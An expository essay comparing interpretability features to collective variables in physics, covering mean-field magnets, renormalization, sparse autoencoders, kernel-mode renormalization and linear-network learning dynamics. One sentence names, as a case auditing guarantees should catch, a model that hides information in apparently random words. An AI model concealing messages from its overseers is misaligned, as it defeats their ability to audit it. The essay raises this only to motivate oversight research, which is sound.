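# Learned features as collective variables in an effective theory of neural networks

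## Collective variables in physics, and features and circuits in networks

A collective variable is a quantity computed from many microscopic parts and used in their place in a higher-level description. Physicists use collective variables when a system has too many parts to follow one by one. They describe a gas by its temperature and pressure instead of the paths of its molecules, and a magnet by its magnetization instead of the states of its atoms. An effective theory is a set of laws written in terms of collective variables and valid within a stated range and error.

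Neural networks, the trained mathematical functions behind current artificial intelligence, can contain many billions of adjustable numbers, and reading the complete list would teach a person almost nothing about what the network will do. Interpretability research, which tries to explain networks from their internal workings, has found more manageable units inside them. A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. A circuit is a set of connected features or components that carries out an identifiable part of the computation. It is an open question whether features and circuits could do for a network what magnetization does for a magnet. Some researchers think a stated rule can merge features into a small set of variables with laws of their own. Others want to derive the variables from the equations of training, or to measure them by disturbing the network and observing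 how it behaves. A sceptical view is that no such small set exists.

### The magnet

Ernest Ising and his adviser Wilhelm Lenz devised the Ising model, the standard simplified model of a magnet. It is a lattice with a spin s at each site that points either up (s = +1) or down (s = −1). Each pair of neighbouring spins contributes −J to the energy if the two agree and +J if they differ, where J is a positive constant. Low energy therefore favours alignment, but heat scrambles the spins. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, defends the model's simplicity because it lets physicists ask when a phase transition is possible at all, a question that extra realism would obscure.

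The magnetization m is the average spin. It is nonzero below a critical temperature Tc, because most spins line up, and zero above it. This makes it an order parameter, a collective variable whose value distinguishes a system's phases. Lev Landau introduced the general concept in 1937, according to the review *Influence of Generic Scale Invariance on Classical and Quantum Phase Transitions*. Other transitions have other order parameters, such as the density difference between a liquid and its vapour. Temperature is a control parameter, a quantity that is set from outside the system and can move it between phases when changed.

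A short calculation, which UConn's *mean-field theory of ferromagnetism* (2025) sets out, shows where the change comes from. Suppose each spin has z neighbours. Replace the value of every neighbour by the average m and ignore the fluctuations around it. Each spin then sits in an effective magnetic field of strength Jzm. The average value of a single spin in a field B at temperature T is tanh(B/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. But the average value of a single spin is m, since all the spins are alike. So m has to satisfy an equation in which it appears on both sides:

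m = tanh(Tc·m/T), with Tc = Jz/k.

At T = 0.8 Tc the equation is m = tanh(1.25m). Starting from m = 1 and repeatedly substituting the result back into the right-hand side gives 0.85, 0.79, 0.75, and eventually about 0.71. Starting from 0.1 leads to the same value, and negative starting values lead to −0.71. Zero is also a solution, but any small departure from it grows. At T = 1.2 Tc the equation becomes m = tanh(0.83m). Starting from 0.5 now gives 0.39, then 0.32, and the values approach zero, which is the only solution at this temperature.

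The approximation predicts a transition even for a single line of spins (z = 2), where Ising's exact calculation found none. On a triangular lattice (z = 6), it puts the critical temperature about 65 per cent too high. Theories of this type generally fail near the critical point because distant spins become correlated there, so the neglected fluctuations no longer cancel (Singh, 2014, *Thermodynamical Phase transitions, the mean-field theories, and the renormalization (semi)group*).

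### Why an order parameter is more than an average

Any set of quantities has an average, even if they don't interact. The average of 10,000 uncoupled spins typically lies within about a hundredth of zero and has no effect on any of them. Flipping one spin leaves the others unchanged. In the magnet, m enters the field that acts on each spin, so the spins together determine m, and m constrains each of them. The value 0.71 reflects how strongly the spins keep one another aligned, which is a property of their organization and not of any single spin.

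Philip Anderson built the argument of *More Is Different* (1972) around this organization. He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few fundamental laws, but denied that one could therefore start from those laws and reconstruct how matter behaves. One of his examples compares molecules. Ammonia is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at its tip, and it inverts, or turns inside out, about thirty billion times a second, so over time it favours neither orientation. Hydrogen phosphide, which is twice as heavy, inverts at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has seen phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate, and it no longer makes sense to ask whether a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms inverts. A large enough body would take longer than the age of the universe to reach the reverse arrangement, even though that arrangement has the same energy. Its parts keep fixed relationships with one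 another, so the body responds to outside forces only as a whole. The magnet's settling at either +0.71 or −0.71 is another example of this behaviour.

Kadanoff explains that a finite system cannot have a phase transition in the strict sense, because its free energy is built from a finite sum of smooth terms and cannot jump. Adding spins only makes the change in magnetization steeper. Trained networks are also finite, so describing them in terms of phases can at most mean that a change becomes sharper as the network or its dataset grows.

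### Electrons in a metal

Magnetization describes a whole system with one number, but a collective variable can also describe only part of a system's behavior. The standard example is David Bohm and David Pines's work on electrons, published from 1951 on. Electrons in a metal repel one another over long distances, so each acts on all the rest, and earlier attempts to calculate the effect had produced infinities. *Emergent Behavior in Strongly Correlated Electron Systems* (Pines, 2016) recounts that Bohm and Pines stopped following individual electrons and wrote an equation of motion for ripples in the electron density, one ripple for each wavelength.

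The equation has three parts. The first makes the ripple oscillate at a fixed rate, the plasma frequency √(4πne²/m), where n is the density of the electrons, e is their charge and m here is their mass. The second comes from the electrons' own motion and matters more at shorter wavelengths. The third couples each ripple to the ripples of every other wavelength. Bohm and Pines dropped the third part, arguing that its contributions have nearly random phases and so almost cancel. Without it, each long-wavelength ripple obeys its own equation. Below a certain wavelength, the electrons' own motion dominates and the ripple picture is no longer useful.

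The density variables accounted for the long-range part of the repulsion between electrons. The electrons remained in the theory, each surrounded by a cloud that screens its charge, with only weak, short-range forces between them. This also explained why earlier theories that ignored the repulsion had worked so well. For aluminium, the calculated energy of one unit of plasma oscillation was 14.7 electronvolts, against about 15.9 measured; for beryllium it was 18.8 against 19.0. The measurements came before the calculations, but the formula left little to adjust except which electrons to count as free.

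Half a century later, Pines drew a different lesson in *The Theory of Everything* (Laughlin and Pines, 2000), which argues that the equation governing everyday matter settles much less than one might hope. Physicists know the equation but cannot solve it accurately for more than about ten particles. The low-energy behaviour of a superconductor depends on a few parameters that experimenters can measure but theorists generally cannot compute. Every crystalline insulator carries sound, whatever its atoms. Laughlin and Pines call such states of matter protectorates, because a higher-level principle protects their behaviour from microscopic detail, and they hold that nobody could find these principles from the equation without experiment.

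Their claim that there is often no deductive link is stronger than their examples require, and they grant that some protectorates can be traced back to the microscopic equation. Theorists have done this for the electron plasma. Protection also means that measuring the sound in a crystal reveals little about its atoms. If networks have variables of this sort, those variables may likewise reveal little about individual weights.

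### Coarse-graining, one step at a time

Coarse-graining uses a stated rule to replace a detailed description with one that has fewer variables. The renormalization group repeats this step and tracks how the laws change from one level of detail to the next. MIT's *The Niemeijer–van Leeuwen Cumulant Approximation* works through an example simple enough to follow by hand.

In an Ising model on a triangular lattice with no external field, let K = J/kT be the strength of the coupling relative to the temperature. We can group the spins into triangles of three and replace each triangle with a single spin chosen by majority vote, which is up if two or three of the original spins are up, and down otherwise. This leaves one third as many spins, spaced √3 times as far apart.

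The next task is to find the coupling K′ between the new spins. Consider a triangle whose vote came out up. Either all three members are up, with relative weight exp(3K), or one of the three is down, which can happen in three ways, each with weight exp(−K). The average value of any one member is therefore

p = (exp(3K) + exp(−K)) / (exp(3K) + 3·exp(−K)).

Two of the original bonds join each pair of neighbouring triangles, so to a first approximation the new coupling is K′ = 2K·p². The new lattice has the same form as the old one but a different K, so one can apply the rule again.

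A coupling that starts at K = 0.30 falls with repeated coarse-graining to 0.28, 0.25, 0.21 and eventually towards zero, where the spins do not interact. If it starts at K = 0.37, it grows without limit, through 0.39, 0.44 and 0.52, and the system approaches perfect order. A fixed point lies between these values at K = 0.3356, where coarse-graining leaves the coupling unchanged. This is the critical point, at which the system looks the same at every scale. The exact value for this lattice is 0.2747, so the approximation is crude, but it gets the structure right.

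Near the fixed point, each step multiplies a small deviation in K by about 1.62. Physicists call this direction relevant because the deviation grows under coarse-graining and determines which phase the magnet ends in. A weak external magnetic field is also relevant, and grows by a factor of about 2.1 per step. When Niemeijer and van Leeuwen carried the calculation further, two more couplings appeared, between more distant spins. In the enlarged space of three couplings, only one direction leads away from the fixed point. Deviations along the others shrink at every step, so those directions are called irrelevant.

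Systems that differ in microscopic detail can share the same large-scale behaviour, which is called universality. For example, two magnets that differ only in irrelevant couplings behave the same way at large scales. According to Freeborn (2026), in *Certifying Learned Variables*, membership in the two-dimensional Ising class depends on the number of dimensions, an order parameter that is a single number with up–down symmetry, and interactions of sufficiently short range, but not on the shape of the lattice. A related property, separation of scales, holds when changes in fine detail move the large-scale quantities by at most a small amount.

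However, a rule that looks sensible can still fail. Kennedy (1996) proved in *Majority Rule at Low Temperatures on the Square and Triangular Lattices* that majority voting in two-by-two blocks on a square lattice is not a well-defined transformation of the Ising model at low enough temperatures. Since the rule can fail on a model as well understood as this one, a rule for merging features needs its own justification.

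### Networks, from weights to features

A neural network is a function f(x; θ) that turns an input x, such as a passage of text encoded as numbers, into an output, such as a probability for each possible next word. The weights θ are adjustable numbers that set how strongly each unit of the network affects the units after it. The units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The resulting numbers, called activations, change with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

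Training begins from random weights. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on a set of examples, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)),

where η is the step size. Take a network with one weight w that computes w·x, and a single example in which the input 2 should give 6. With w = 1 the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so a step size of 0.05 moves w to 1.8, and the error drops to 5.76. Large networks do the same with billions of weights at once.

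Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers know the equations of motion for a neural network's training and can record every weight and activation. Training is hard to understand because it is complex, not because any of it is hidden. Physicists are in a similar position with ordinary matter, except that they cannot record every electron.

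The activations of a layer define a point in a space with one axis per unit. Interpretability researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in this space, and the point's position along that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. Directions are more useful than single units because of superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have units by giving them directions that are not at right angles to one another.

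Three features can share two units in this way if their directions lie 120 degrees apart in the plane. When only feature A is present, at strength 1, measuring along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero then recovers the exact strengths of all three features. When A and B are both present at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so A and B each appear at half strength. Superposition therefore works well only if few features are present at once, and it makes each unit help represent several features.

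A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network meant to undo the mixing. It rewrites the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, where each entry is a direction. Training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the entries used, so the result is a compromise between accuracy and brevity. According to *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (Greenspan, Berman and colleagues, 2026), the method grew out of a hypothesis about how networks represent features, which researchers confirmed in a toy setting before they scaled the method up.

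The features found depend on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. In a larger dictionary, a single "scientist" feature may split into features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Greenspan and colleagues compare this to a change of resolution in physics, and warn that the tool's resolution may not match the finest structure the network has learned.

A circuit consists of features and the weights that connect them. For example, a hypothetical small circuit might consist of a feature that is active while a quotation is open and later weights that carry its activity to the output, where it raises the probability of a closing quotation mark.

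The strength of a feature meets the minimal definition of a collective variable because it summarizes many activations. It is more like magnetization than a plain average if it also affects later computation. A researcher can find a direction that tracks the topic of a text even though no later weights use it. The open-quotation feature does affect later computation, so in that respect it is a better analogue of magnetization than the topic direction.

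### Two theories and four demands

An effective theory of networks might describe training or the trained network. A theory of training describes how the weights change, with dataset size or step size as control parameters. A theory of the trained network holds the weights fixed and predicts how activations and outputs respond to an input. Similarly, one can study how order forms in a magnet as the metal cools, or how the cold metal responds to a field. Simon and colleagues focus on training and describe their programme as a physics of deep learning, with interpretability as its biology.

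A variable may work in one theory but not the other. The average loss over a dataset can follow a smooth curve through training without predicting how the finished network will respond to a particular sentence. The open-quotation feature predicts a response to a sentence, but its growth during training may not follow a simple law. Evidence that a variable works in one theory should therefore not count as evidence that it works in the other. A candidate variable has to meet four requirements in whichever theory it belongs to.

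A set of variables has closure if their present values are enough to predict their own future, or the output, without further microscopic detail. The mean-field equation has closure because, at a given temperature, m determines the field and the field determines m. Bohm and Pines obtained closure by dropping a term, and only for long wavelengths. In networks, one can test for closure formally by checking whether adding microscopic detail to the variables improves the prediction.

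Closure alone is easy to achieve, because the full list of spins or activations always provides it, so the variables must also be few. Sparse autoencoders meet this second requirement only in part. Their dictionaries usually have more entries than the layer has units, so they increase the total number of variables and reduce only the number active on a given input. This gives a shorter description if the active entries are enough for the prediction, but it may not if the prediction also needs the whole dictionary and a map of its connections.

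The variables should also be invariant under changes that ought not to matter. Freeborn calls a quantity a proxy if it predicts well in the cases observed but fails under such a change, and mentions a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. The list of changes has to be fixed without regard to which changes the variables survive, or the test could not rule anything out. For the Ising model, the list comes from universality, and on that basis Freeborn accepts even a coarse-graining rule that a neural network learned from samples of spins. There is no agreed list for neural networks yet. A different random start, a rephrased question or a larger dictionary all seem like changes that should not affect a good variable, but so far no theorem supports that judgement.

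The last requirement is that the variable predict a change before it happens. The researcher has to name the variable, and the value at which the change will come, while the training run is still going. Agreement after the fact is weak evidence even in physics. The improved block-spin calculation gave 1.053 for a quantity whose exact value is 1, but according to MIT the match is probably accidental. A variable chosen after a network has acquired an ability, because it happened to move at the right moment, has not passed this test.

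## The case for coarse-graining features into an effective theory

In the magnet, majority voting merged many spins into fewer, and a formula gave the coupling between the new spins. Interpretability has no equivalent rule. A sparse autoencoder produces a long list of features, but no procedure for merging them and no estimate of what a researcher loses by ignoring some. Greenspan and colleagues think renormalization can provide both, and they call their programme scale-aware interpretability.

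Greenspan and colleagues argue from the structure of the data. A language model has to track the topic, speaker and tone of a text, which stay the same over long stretches, as well as the grammar and exact wording, which change from word to word. If the network's features inherit this structure, many fine features should affect its broad behaviour only through a few coarser ones. There is also some evidence that features are suitable variables to coarse-grain. Sparse autoencoders compress activations more efficiently than principal component analysis, the standard method for finding high-variance directions, and many of the directions they find correspond to recognizable concepts. Greenspan and colleagues want to borrow the questions physicists ask about a coarse-graining rule, and what they know about how such a rule can fail, without claiming that networks are renormalizable in the physicist's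 strict sense.

### What the procedure takes in and returns

The procedure starts from a set of features. A feature here is any quantity computed from a network's inputs, weights, activations or gradients that a researcher can follow through coarse-graining and relate to behaviour. The researcher also needs a notion of scale, which orders the features from fine to coarse, and a cutoff, beyond which the description drops the finer ones. The researcher then chooses an observable, which is a measurable behaviour that the description must preserve, and an error budget ε. The procedure should then return a smaller set of effective features, a ranking of them by their contribution to the observable, and a bound on the influence of everything left out.

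Suppose, for example, that a layer has separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Their strengths e, t and g lie between 0 and 1, and at most one is active at a time. Let the observable X be the network's score for continuing with a word about research, and let

X = 1.02e + 0.99t + 1.00g.

If we tolerate an error of up to 0.05, we can merge the three features into a single "scientist" feature S = e + t + g and write X = S, since the error never exceeds 0.02. Now let Y = 3e + 0.1g be the score for the word "relativity". The best multiple of S is off by as much as 1.5, so the merged feature is useless for predicting Y.

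Whether a feature is relevant therefore depends on which observable we measure and at what scale. Greenspan and colleagues expect that coarse-graining a network indefinitely would leave only noise, so they would stop at the scale of the behaviour they want to predict.

### The guarantee

Exchanging Einstein for Turing at equal strength leaves S unchanged, so it is a move in an irrelevant direction. It changes X by at most 0.03. The programme's central aim is to prove statements of this kind for real networks: disturbances confined to the irrelevant directions cannot change observable X by more than ε. If h stands for the activations and δ for a disturbance, the requirement is

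|X(h + δ) − X(h)| ≤ ε for every permitted δ in the irrelevant directions.

δ must be bounded, as in the example where it ranges from 0 to 1, because a disturbance that can grow without limit has a large effect even when the sensitivity to it is tiny. The requirement must hold in every case, so it is much stricter than a low reconstruction error, which is an average over typical inputs. Greenspan and colleagues want to cover rare and possibly catastrophic cases, such as a model that hides information in apparently random words. With such a bound, an auditor could rule out that the discarded detail conceals anything able to shift X by more than ε. The researchers treat the strict bound as the ideal and think a probabilistic version is reasonably achievable.

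The guarantee depends on a property that they call hierarchical conditional independence. Given the coarse variables, the finer ones should add almost nothing to the prediction of the observable:

P(X | coarse, fine) ≈ P(X | coarse).

Closure has to hold, within a stated tolerance, at each step up the hierarchy, for instance when "scientist" replaces "Einstein" and again when "person with a profession" replaces "scientist".

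Physicists usually get this property by keeping interactions local, so that fine detail in one region has little effect far away. Some coarse-graining rules don't keep them local. For example, averaging over some of the spins in a two-dimensional Ising model gives an exact description of the remaining spins, but it includes interactions between distant ones. Dropping those interactions restores locality but makes the description inexact.

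In a network, a researcher can disturb the supposedly irrelevant directions and check whether X stays within its budget. A single violation refutes the guarantee, but a finite number of tests can't prove that it holds for every disturbance. A violation might mean that the researcher chose the wrong scale, put the cutoff in the wrong place or measured relevance badly. It might also be caused by what physicists call a dangerously irrelevant variable, one that shrinks under coarse-graining but still has a decisive effect on large-scale behaviour. Ranking features by variance can lead researchers to discard such a variable. A feature that is active on one input in a million, at strength 100, has a variance of about 0.01. A feature that switches evenly between −1 and +1 has a variance of 1, so the ranking would discard the rare feature first.

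### Implicit and explicit renormalization

Greenspan and colleagues call coarse-graining implicit renormalization when a network performs it, during training or while processing an input, and explicit renormalization when a researcher imposes it afterwards.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, are their main example of the implicit kind. During training, a fixed process adds noise to clean images in small steps, destroying textures and edges before the overall composition. The network learns to reverse these steps one at a time. The noise level acts as the scale, and features that remain predictive across many noise levels are candidates for the relevant ones. Designers choose the sequence of noise levels, but the network learns what to represent at each. The parallel with physics is incomplete because a diffusion model transforms samples of data almost reversibly,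 whereas a block-spin step acts on a system's interactions and permanently discards information.

Language models have no such ready-made scale. One could order their features by how long each stays constant in a text or how easily the network learns it, but these two orderings may differ.

Sparse autoencoders are a form of explicit renormalization. The main example is the "scientist" feature, which splits into features for individual scientists in larger dictionaries. Whether such splits reflect the network's structure or are produced by the autoencoder is a separate, empirical question. The parallel with physics is incomplete because ordinary dictionaries of different sizes are trained separately, with no stated rule for combining the individual scient's features back into one. In the magnet, that rule was the entire method. Matryoshka sparse autoencoders come closer to the physical case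 because they nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. Clustering and pruning neurons are other explicit renormalization schemes.

The goal is to match a tool's resolution to the network's own implicit cutoff. The proposed evidence for such cutoffs is activation directions with very little variance and gaps in the spectra of kernels. A kernel is a function that measures how similarly a network treats two inputs. Its eigenfunctions, or modes, are patterns ranked by how readily the network learns them.

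### A worked calculation for wide networks

Much of the programme is still a proposal. Greenspan and colleagues leave for future work both a toy model trained on data with a known hierarchy and a general tool for extracting effective features from real networks. The most complete calculation so far, in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (Peraza Coppola, Helias and Ringel, 2025), uses kernel modes instead of the features that interpretability researchers usually study. It carries out both halves of a renormalization step, removing variables and rescaling those that remain. Several earlier attempts had left out the rescaling.

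They started from an infinitely wide network, whose behaviour a fixed kernel determines. They assumed that the eigenvalue of mode k falls as a power law, λ = k^−(1+α), as it does for many real datasets. After training on P examples, the network's average output contains the fraction

λ / (λ + κ/P)

of whatever mode k contributes to the correct answer. Here κ sets the amount of noise and regularization in training. In their simulations α was 0.2, κ about 3.98 and P 1,000. With these values, the network learns about 94 per cent of mode 10, half of mode 100 and 6 per cent of mode 1,000. Mode 100 therefore marks the boundary between what the network can learn and what it cannot.

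In a network of finite width, the modes also affect one another. Peraza Coppola and colleagues represented this interaction with an extra term of strength U that grows with the fourth power of the error. They then averaged over the highest modes, which the network barely learns, and relabelled the rest to fill the original range, using mode number where a theory of a magnet would use distance. They calculated how κ and U had to change as a result.

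For U = 0.05, the renormalized theory predicted the simulated error in each mode more accurately than either a theory without the interaction or one with a first-order correction. Its predictions were least accurate near the boundary between learnable and unlearnable modes.

A second test compared three simulated systems. The first had 1,000 training examples. The second had 500 and the same settings, and its errors were larger. The third also had 500, but used values of κ and U calculated from the renormalization equations. Its errors matched those of the first system, mode by mode, after allowing for the number of examples. Without the interaction, halving κ along with P would have been enough, since only their ratio matters. The equations supplied the further correction that the interaction requires. The test was a success for the method, because adjusting two parameters made up for 500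 missing modes.

Peraza Coppola and colleagues call the exercise an artificial form of transfer, and it does not mean that a practical network can manage with half the data. The exercise depends on strong regularization, and their approximation predicts the same error on new examples as on the training examples.

They also found a form of universality. As the dataset size P grows, the interaction matters less, and networks with different values of U behave more like the infinitely wide one. But convergence is slow: with the exponents from their simulations, the slowest-decaying correction shrinks relative to the leading term as P^(−1/6), so a thousandfold increase in data reduces it by a factor of only about three. Microscopic differences may therefore still be visible at realistic dataset sizes.

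### Choosing neurons by mapping entropy

A simpler kind of coarse-graining keeps some neurons and discards the others. In *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations*, Mele, Castagna and colleagues (2026) asked whether one can use neurons' activity alone, without the correct answers, to choose which ones to keep. They adapted a method for simplifying models of large biological molecules.

For every input, they recorded whether each neuron in a layer was positive or negative, which gave a pattern of signs φ with some frequency p(φ). If one keeps only a subset of the neurons, some patterns become indistinguishable. One can try to recover the original frequencies by dividing the frequency of each reduced pattern equally among the full patterns that fit it. Calling the recovered frequencies q(φ), the mapping entropy is

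S = Σ p(φ) log[p(φ)/q(φ)].

It is zero if the recovery is perfect, and a larger value means that the subset has lost more information about the frequencies.

In an example with three neurons, the first two always agree and are positive half the time, while the third is independently positive 90 per cent of the time. Keeping the first and third neurons gives a mapping entropy of zero, because the first determines the second. Keeping the first and second gives 0.37, because dividing the probability equally between the third neuron's two states wrongly makes it positive half the time.

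Mele and colleagues first tried the method where they knew how many neurons the task required. A small "teacher" network generated answers, and a larger "student" network learned to reproduce them. When the researchers built students from exact copies of the teacher's neurons, minimizing the mapping entropy selected one copy of each, which meant 2 neurons out of 10 in one case and 5 out of 25 in another. The trained students' weights typically overlapped with the teacher's by about 0.999, where 1 is an exact match, but the best subset represented the teacher's neurons evenly only when it contained 4 neurons in the smaller student and 15 in the larger.

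The method detects whether neurons are statistically distinguishable, not whether they do the same job. In the terms of Greenspan and colleagues' scheme, it has no observable and no error budget, so it cannot dismiss small differences between near-copies as irrelevant. As a result, it ends up with fifteen neurons where five would nearly do.

The method found structure that nobody had specified in advance. In a second task, a network with 30 hidden neurons had to tell rapidly varying signals from slowly varying ones. Its neurons separated into 15 that responded to a small part of the input and 15 with wave-like weights across the whole input. Either group could do the task alone. Early in training, the best subsets consisted almost entirely of localized neurons. By epoch 1,000, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, the best subsets of ten or more neurons were almost entirely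 from the wave-like group. Mixed subsets generally scored worse than those dominated by one group. A description based on the best neurons at one stage of training would therefore have used the wrong neurons at another.

Mele and colleagues then deleted the unselected neurons and measured accuracy. Subsets of 8 or 12 neurons did better than typical random subsets of the same size, but subsets of 22 did no better. On the task of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, the advantage was clearest between 3 and 12 neurons out of 30. In the signal task, they had to readjust the output threshold after each deletion to keep accuracy from dropping to about 50 per cent. They did not compare the method with pruning methods that use the correct answers. The results show that activity statistics carry some information about which neurons matter, in layers of at most 30 neurons. The method also does not yet address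 superposition, because it keeps or removes whole neurons.

### Scale, locality and missing fixed points

Physicists use distance to decide which spins to group. Neural networks have several candidate measures of closeness and no agreed way to choose between them. For example, two words can be close together in a text, close in meaning, or similar according to a kernel. In an earlier post, *Renormalization Redux*, Lauren Greenspan and Dmitry Vaintrob list a network's width, its depth and some characteristic scale of the data as competing scales, and say they are unsure how these are related. Peraza Coppola and colleagues likewise write that deep learning lacks a precise notion of scale, let alone a standard one. Greenspan and colleagues class dictionary size as a control parameter, not as a direction for coarse-graining. If they are right, the splitting of the "scientist" feature illustrates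 their idea but doesn't provide the scale it requires.

A poor choice of what to group can make coarse-graining useless. If the last sentence of a story depends on a name in the first, grouping neighbouring words separates two strongly connected parts of the text, and the coarse description must include a long-range interaction between them. With enough such interactions, it would be no easier to use than the original network.

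Greenspan and colleagues are somewhat reassured by physics, where many different coarse-graining schemes lead to the same effective theory and the choice of scheme is "quite forgiving in practice". The Ising model at its critical point has two equivalent descriptions, and a smoothing step that is local in one is non-local in the other.

The calculation for wide networks gives more direct support. Each mode interacts with all the others, however distant in the ranking, yet Peraza Coppola and colleagues could still separate relevant interactions from irrelevant ones. They could not, however, describe a coupling's growth with a single rate, as physicists can near a fixed point. In one case they analyse, with α = 0.2, halving the number of modes multiplies the interaction's effects by 2.6 to 5.3. The interaction is clearly relevant because the whole range lies above 1, but its growth is less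 predictable than in a magnet.

Fixed points are a harder problem. In physics, the choice of scheme matters little, largely because different schemes lead to the same fixed point, but Greenspan and colleagues concede that networks are not guaranteed to have one. Peraza Coppola and colleagues looked for the fixed point that governs the corresponding theory in physics and found that their equations do not have it in the usual sense. The fixed point they did find describes an infinitely wide network whose modes do not interact. Such a network barely changes its internal representation during training, so it is a poor model of how features form.

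Greenspan and colleagues can reply that their guarantee does not require universality. A bound on the influence of fine detail could hold for one network and one observable even if no other network shared the same large-scale behaviour. That would be enough for an audit, but researchers might have to repeat the analysis for every new model, so the theory would save much less work than effective theories do in physics.

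They also concede that a network may need many variables even at its coarsest useful level, and reply that any large reduction would still have practical value. This is a reasonable defence of the tool. But a description reduced from a million features to ten thousand would not be much like magnetization, and its variables would be few only relative to the original million.

### Local circuits on a renormalized background

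Vaintrob has suggested a way to work with many variables. In the comments on *Renormalization Redux*, a reader asked how a field theory could describe a system as differentiated as a tiger, and Vaintrob answered with the example of an impure metal.

Physicists begin with the regular lattice of a pure metal. Coarse-graining it yields a background theory with its own collective variables, including phonons, which are quantized vibrations of the lattice. In principle, physicists could calculate the theory's parameters from the microscopic laws, but measuring them is much easier. Impurities break the lattice's regularity. Far from the impurities, physicists can treat them all as random noise. Close to one, it is better to keep the nearest few as separate objects and average only over the distant ones.

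Vaintrob hopes to do the same with networks. To explain a particular behaviour, a researcher would identify the few circuits that matter in that context and describe them individually, however messy they are. A renormalized background would represent all the other circuits together:

behaviour ≈ a few local circuits + background + corrections from other layers.

The list of circuits would change with the context, just as the nearest impurities change with position, so no single small set of variables would have to work everywhere. Bohm and Pines's theory of metals similarly kept individual electrons alongside collective oscillations. Both descriptions are useful only if the part that stays discrete is small or simple enough to handle.

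Researchers who explain a network through features normally report how much of its behaviour they fail to reproduce. As a modest first step, Vaintrob also proposes that they model the unexplained part as approximately Gaussian noise, with no regularities beyond correlations. The unexplained part can be treated as background if this model fits, but a poor fit means the list of circuits is still missing some structure.

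A Gaussian background would also let us estimate the risk of ignoring it. If the remainder shifts an observable with a standard deviation of 0.01, a shift larger than 0.05 in either direction should occur about once in 1.7 million inputs. However, that estimate depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where there are few data to check it, and a rare hidden behaviour is likely to make it wrong. Greenspan and colleagues want renormalization to solve several problems, including Gaussian noise assumptions that fail when the inputs change. Vaintrob's background could make an explanation more accurate on ordinary inputs, but the worst-case guarantee would need a separate argument that the remainder stays harmless on unfamiliar ones.

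## The case for variables derived from the equations of training

Greenspan and colleagues start with features that someone has already found and look for a rule to merge them. Bohm and Pines, by contrast, described electrons in a metal by density ripples because the equation of motion showed that long ripples evolve almost independently of everything else. A variable chosen this way is useful in calculations whether or not a person finds it meaningful. Simon and colleagues want a theory of neural networks built on such variables, and they call this theory learning mechanics.

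Gradients move a network's weights during training much as forces move objects in mechanics. Simon and colleagues want laws that start from the training procedure, that experiments can contradict, and that have stated limits. These laws would describe aggregates over many weights and accurately predict typical behaviour, whereas Greenspan and colleagues want worst-case guarantees. Simon and colleagues liken this approach to physics and interpretability to biology, and they also see room for a psychology that studies a model's capabilities, personality and goals.

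Sharpness, the curvature of the loss in the direction where it curves most, is an aggregate that already follows a simple law in realistic networks. On a loss shaped like a parabola with curvature h, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, where η is the step size. If h is greater than 2/η, every step overshoots by more than the last. Simon and colleagues describe experiments in which Jeremy Cohen and others trained three architectures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, using the whole dataset at every step. Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there. For a step size of 0.02, one could therefore forecast a sharpness near 100 before the run began, though this value does not indicate what the network has learned about the photographs. Theorists can explain why sharpness stops rising, but not yet why it rises in realistic networks.

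### Modes in a linear network

In simpler networks, the same approach yields variables that do describe what the network learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied a network with one hidden layer whose units only sum their weighted inputs. It computes y = W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the weight matrices into and out of the hidden layer. A single matrix could compute the same function, but training is still nonlinear because W₁ and W₂ are multiplied together.

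The data enter the calculation through the correlations between inputs and outputs. The singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations into modes. Each mode pairs a pattern of inputs with a pattern of outputs and has a strength s. In a dataset of living things and their properties, for instance, a strong mode might link the difference between plants and animals to properties such as having roots, and a weaker mode might separate birds from fish.

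Saxe and colleagues assumed that the steps are small enough to treat training as continuous, and that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. They also assumed a special starting point in which each mode has its own direction in the hidden layer, at right angles to the others, and its incoming and outgoing weights are equally large.

Let p be the size of the weights that carry a mode into the hidden layer, and q the size of those that carry it out. The strength of the mode in the network is then a = pq, and gradient descent gives

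τ·dp/dt = q(s − a) and τ·dq/dt = p(s − a),

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. By the product rule, τ·da/dt = (p² + q²)(s − a). Since p and q are equal, p² + q² is the same as 2a, so

τ·da/dt = 2a(s − a).

The individual weights have dropped out. The growth of a depends only on a itself and on s, which a researcher can calculate from the data before training starts. Growth is slow at first because a is small, then fast, then slow again as a approaches s. Solving the equation gives the time at which the network has learned half of the mode:

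t = (τ/2s)·ln((s − a₀)/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting strength. Let a₀ be 0.001. For a mode with s = 3, the logarithm is about 8.01, and dividing it by 6 gives 1.33τ. For a mode with s = 1, the logarithm is 6.91, and dividing by 2 gives 3.45τ. These times are the same for a network with a dozen weights and one with a million.

When the stronger mode is half learned, the weaker one has only reached 0.014. By 2τ the summed squared error of the two modes has dropped from about 10 to 0.9, and the weaker mode accounts for nearly all of what remains. The error then changes little until that mode starts to grow quickly too. Someone watching only the error would see a sudden improvement, a plateau and another improvement, although neither the data nor the learning rate had changed.

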